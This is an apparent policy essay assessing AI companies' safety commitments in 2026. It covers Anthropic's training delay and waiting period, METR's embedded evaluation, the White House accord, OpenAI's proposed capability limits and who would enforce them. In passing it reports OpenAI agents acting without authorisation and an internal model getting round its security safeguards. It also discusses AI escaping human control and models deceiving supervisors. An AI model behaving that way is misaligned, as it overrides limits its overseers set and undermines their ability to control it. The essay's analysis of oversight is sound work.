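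Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones, much as a peaceful tribe does in Schmookler's parable. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic repealed its rule in public instead of secretly breaking it, but the episode still supports Muñoz's worry that a rule gives little protection if its maker can easily repeal it.

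### Pauses and inspectors

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted without authorisation. It paused again in September, after an internal model got round its security safeguards (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). These pauses count for more than the earlier promises, because OpenAI could have continued and had strong commercial reasons to. But it stopped only after something had gone wrong, and a company that waits for an incident is relying on the first serious one being recoverable.

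On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He was worried by OpenAI's incident and by signs that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. This is one answer to Dai's question about what a pause would be for, though Dai would probably object that two years would not correct the flaws of the people doing that work.

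Amodei proposed, as a first step, that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who have an employee's access inside a company and check its safety practice. He took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank, and he immediately committed Anthropic to it. He also proposed that democratic governments help companies coordinate and that the United States seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

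On 15 October Anthropic began giving employee-level access to its models to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argued that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic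 grants METR employee-level access*.

METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the increase. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without access. But the finding was a mild test of METR's independence, because it supported Amodei's warnings and made Anthropic's products look useful. A harder test would be a finding that could lose Anthropic a large customer or delay a launch.

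On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing any problems. Basu (2026) summed up these terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord created no new legal requirement, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding.

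The accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Presumably, each company can therefore choose its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat.

### A delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

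The company used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could better detect misuse.

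Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He admitted that smaller research projects, which continued, would make up for part of it (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although some index funds had to buy them then anyway.

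Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the new training starts. The post also says that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October prospectus. Because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal action, such a disclosure would be some evidence that the delay is real, though not that Anthropic used the time well.

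### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei's larger fear was full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. He said no model could do this yet, but one might soon. To slow the process, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. During that time, people could study the model, and the company could still use it for safety work, though it would decide for itself which work counted as safety.

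Amodei wanted the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The effect is modest because a company can continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend heavily on the forecasting model, but they suggest that the wait alone would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

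Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles that Amodei proposed for a law on frontier companies, including the waiting period. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could block their training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety.

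Amodei had already asked the government in June to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he preferred thresholds to a cap on computing power because they give companies a reason to make their models safer. Improving its safeguards would allow a company to move past a threshold but not a cap. However, he proposed no specific thresholds and described Anthropic's own measures as experiments that it might not keep.

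### "We would stop"

Amodei still opposed halting AI development altogether. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed it was possible to build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is a remarkable promise for the head of a large public company to make, but it leaves every part of the decision to Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks why Amodei thinks the company would notice if it could no longer build AI safely, and why it would then stop. The first question is harder to answer, because Anthropic has hired people who mostly share its belief that safe AI is possible, and its income depends on that belief. If the belief were false, the same people would have to discover this while working to prove it true.

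Anthropic could make the promise more useful by publishing in advance what evidence would make it stop, such as a particular result on a test of whether a model was deceiving its supervisors. Outsiders could then see whether that result had occurred. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly did this, but the company later removed the commitment to pause, so publishing a test would not guarantee that it stopped. The company would at least have to explain publicly why it had ignored the result.

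### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may surpass people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI system with perfectly human values could escape control if the gap in intelligence between it and the people overseeing it grew too large, and that society should therefore decide how large the gap may become. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

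*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still supervise what the models were doing.

To measure capability, OpenAI proposed combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came next at each of N places, then

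perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct word a one in 20 chance would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. The result depends on which texts a company uses and how its software divides them into words or parts of words, so different companies' figures are hard to compare. It also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged both problems, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its private code.

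Perplexity is also a strange measure of how far AI has surpassed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* that even fairly small models predicted the next token better than people did. Those models were much worse than people at most other things. Perplexity may still help to track a single company's progress, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common scale. But it cannot show when people have stopped understanding what a model is doing, and OpenAI says the first limit should depend on that.

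OpenAI said it wanted an agreement because a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Who sets the limits, judges them and enforces them

| Step | Who sets the standard | Who judges compliance | Who enforces it |
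|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies and the White House | Nobody officially, though researchers have tried | Nobody |
| Seoul pledges, 2024 | Each company | Each company | Each company |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| White House accord, 2026 | The White House in outline, the companies in detail | Internal teams and outside auditors | Each company's board |
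| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR able to report on it | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The companies together | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI does not say |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress and an agency | The agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency, which could block training |

Between 2023 and 2026 the companies gave outsiders a larger role in judging whether they kept their commitments, but no power to enforce them. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, which might embarrass the company or encourage a government to act, but it cannot stop a training run. Only Amodei's proposed law would give someone outside the companies that power, and Congress would have to pass it.

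### Whether the companies want rules that suit them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and on this view Anthropic does so by frightening the public into demanding rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a similar complaint about the second essay from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep newcomers out.

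Amodei replies that the law would cover only frontier companies, so a small company could ignore it. This does not fully answer Le Pogam, because a small company that succeeded would eventually come under the law too. But the waiting period would most hold back the company whose new models were the most advanced and were doing most of its research. Anthropic fits that description fairly well, and a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to start with this rule. The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for the thresholds, because an agency would need experts to set them, and many of the best-qualified people work for the companies or used to.

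A rule can be sound even if the company that asks for it stands to profit. DuPont, then the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, began to support international limits on them in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, but the gases were destroying the ozone layer. A better test of Amodei's proposal is whether people with nothing to gain from it would reach the same conclusion, and some of them think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

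### Who would check the regulator

Le Pogam also pointed out that Amodei wrote at length about keeping AI under control but didn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. An agency with this power might block a company because the president disliked its owner, or approve a dangerous model because its own experts had made a mistake.

Parts of Amodei's plan reduce this danger, though he did not present them as an answer to it. He wanted to still let states pass stricter laws and injured people sue a company even if it had obeyed the regulator, so a state or a court might act if the agency were too lenient. This resembles Madison's circle of institutions that check one another. These measures give less protection against an agency that is too harsh, but a company could challenge the agency in court, and people can lift a mistaken block on training later.

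### Rivals who carry on

Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. Amodei accepted that voluntary restraint was not enough, because a single company that refused to take part could endanger everybody. He concluded that only a law could make every company comply.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, however. Amodei said that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would use up about four months of that lead. The United States might accept such a delay without falling behind, particularly if it also limited China's access to advanced chips, as Amodei recommended. But he thought a delay of a year or two would make a real difference, and that is longer than the lead. A delay that long would probably require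 China to slow down too, which makes his third step, an international agreement, much more important than the others.

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may hesitate to publish a damaging report if the company could respond by cutting off its access. CNA reported that researchers were already worried about AI companies influencing evaluators by limiting publication and controlling access. Thezvi writes that companies have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

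METR's right to publish without permission answers part of this objection. A law that required every frontier company to admit evaluators would answer more of it, because a company could no longer punish an honest report by ending the arrangement. Having a public body assign and pay the evaluators would help further. Amodei's comparison with banking suggests such an arrangement, since bank supervisors answer to the government and a bank cannot dismiss them.

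The size of the team is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. More evaluators would help with the reading, but they would not correct any mistaken assumption they share with the developers.

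The next evidence should come in January 2027, when Anthropic must either begin the delayed training or extend the delay. If it extends the delay, it will have put its own judgement of safety ahead of its schedule for a second time, at some disadvantage to itself. If it begins training, the decision will be harder to interpret unless METR publishes its own view of whether the safety work was ready.
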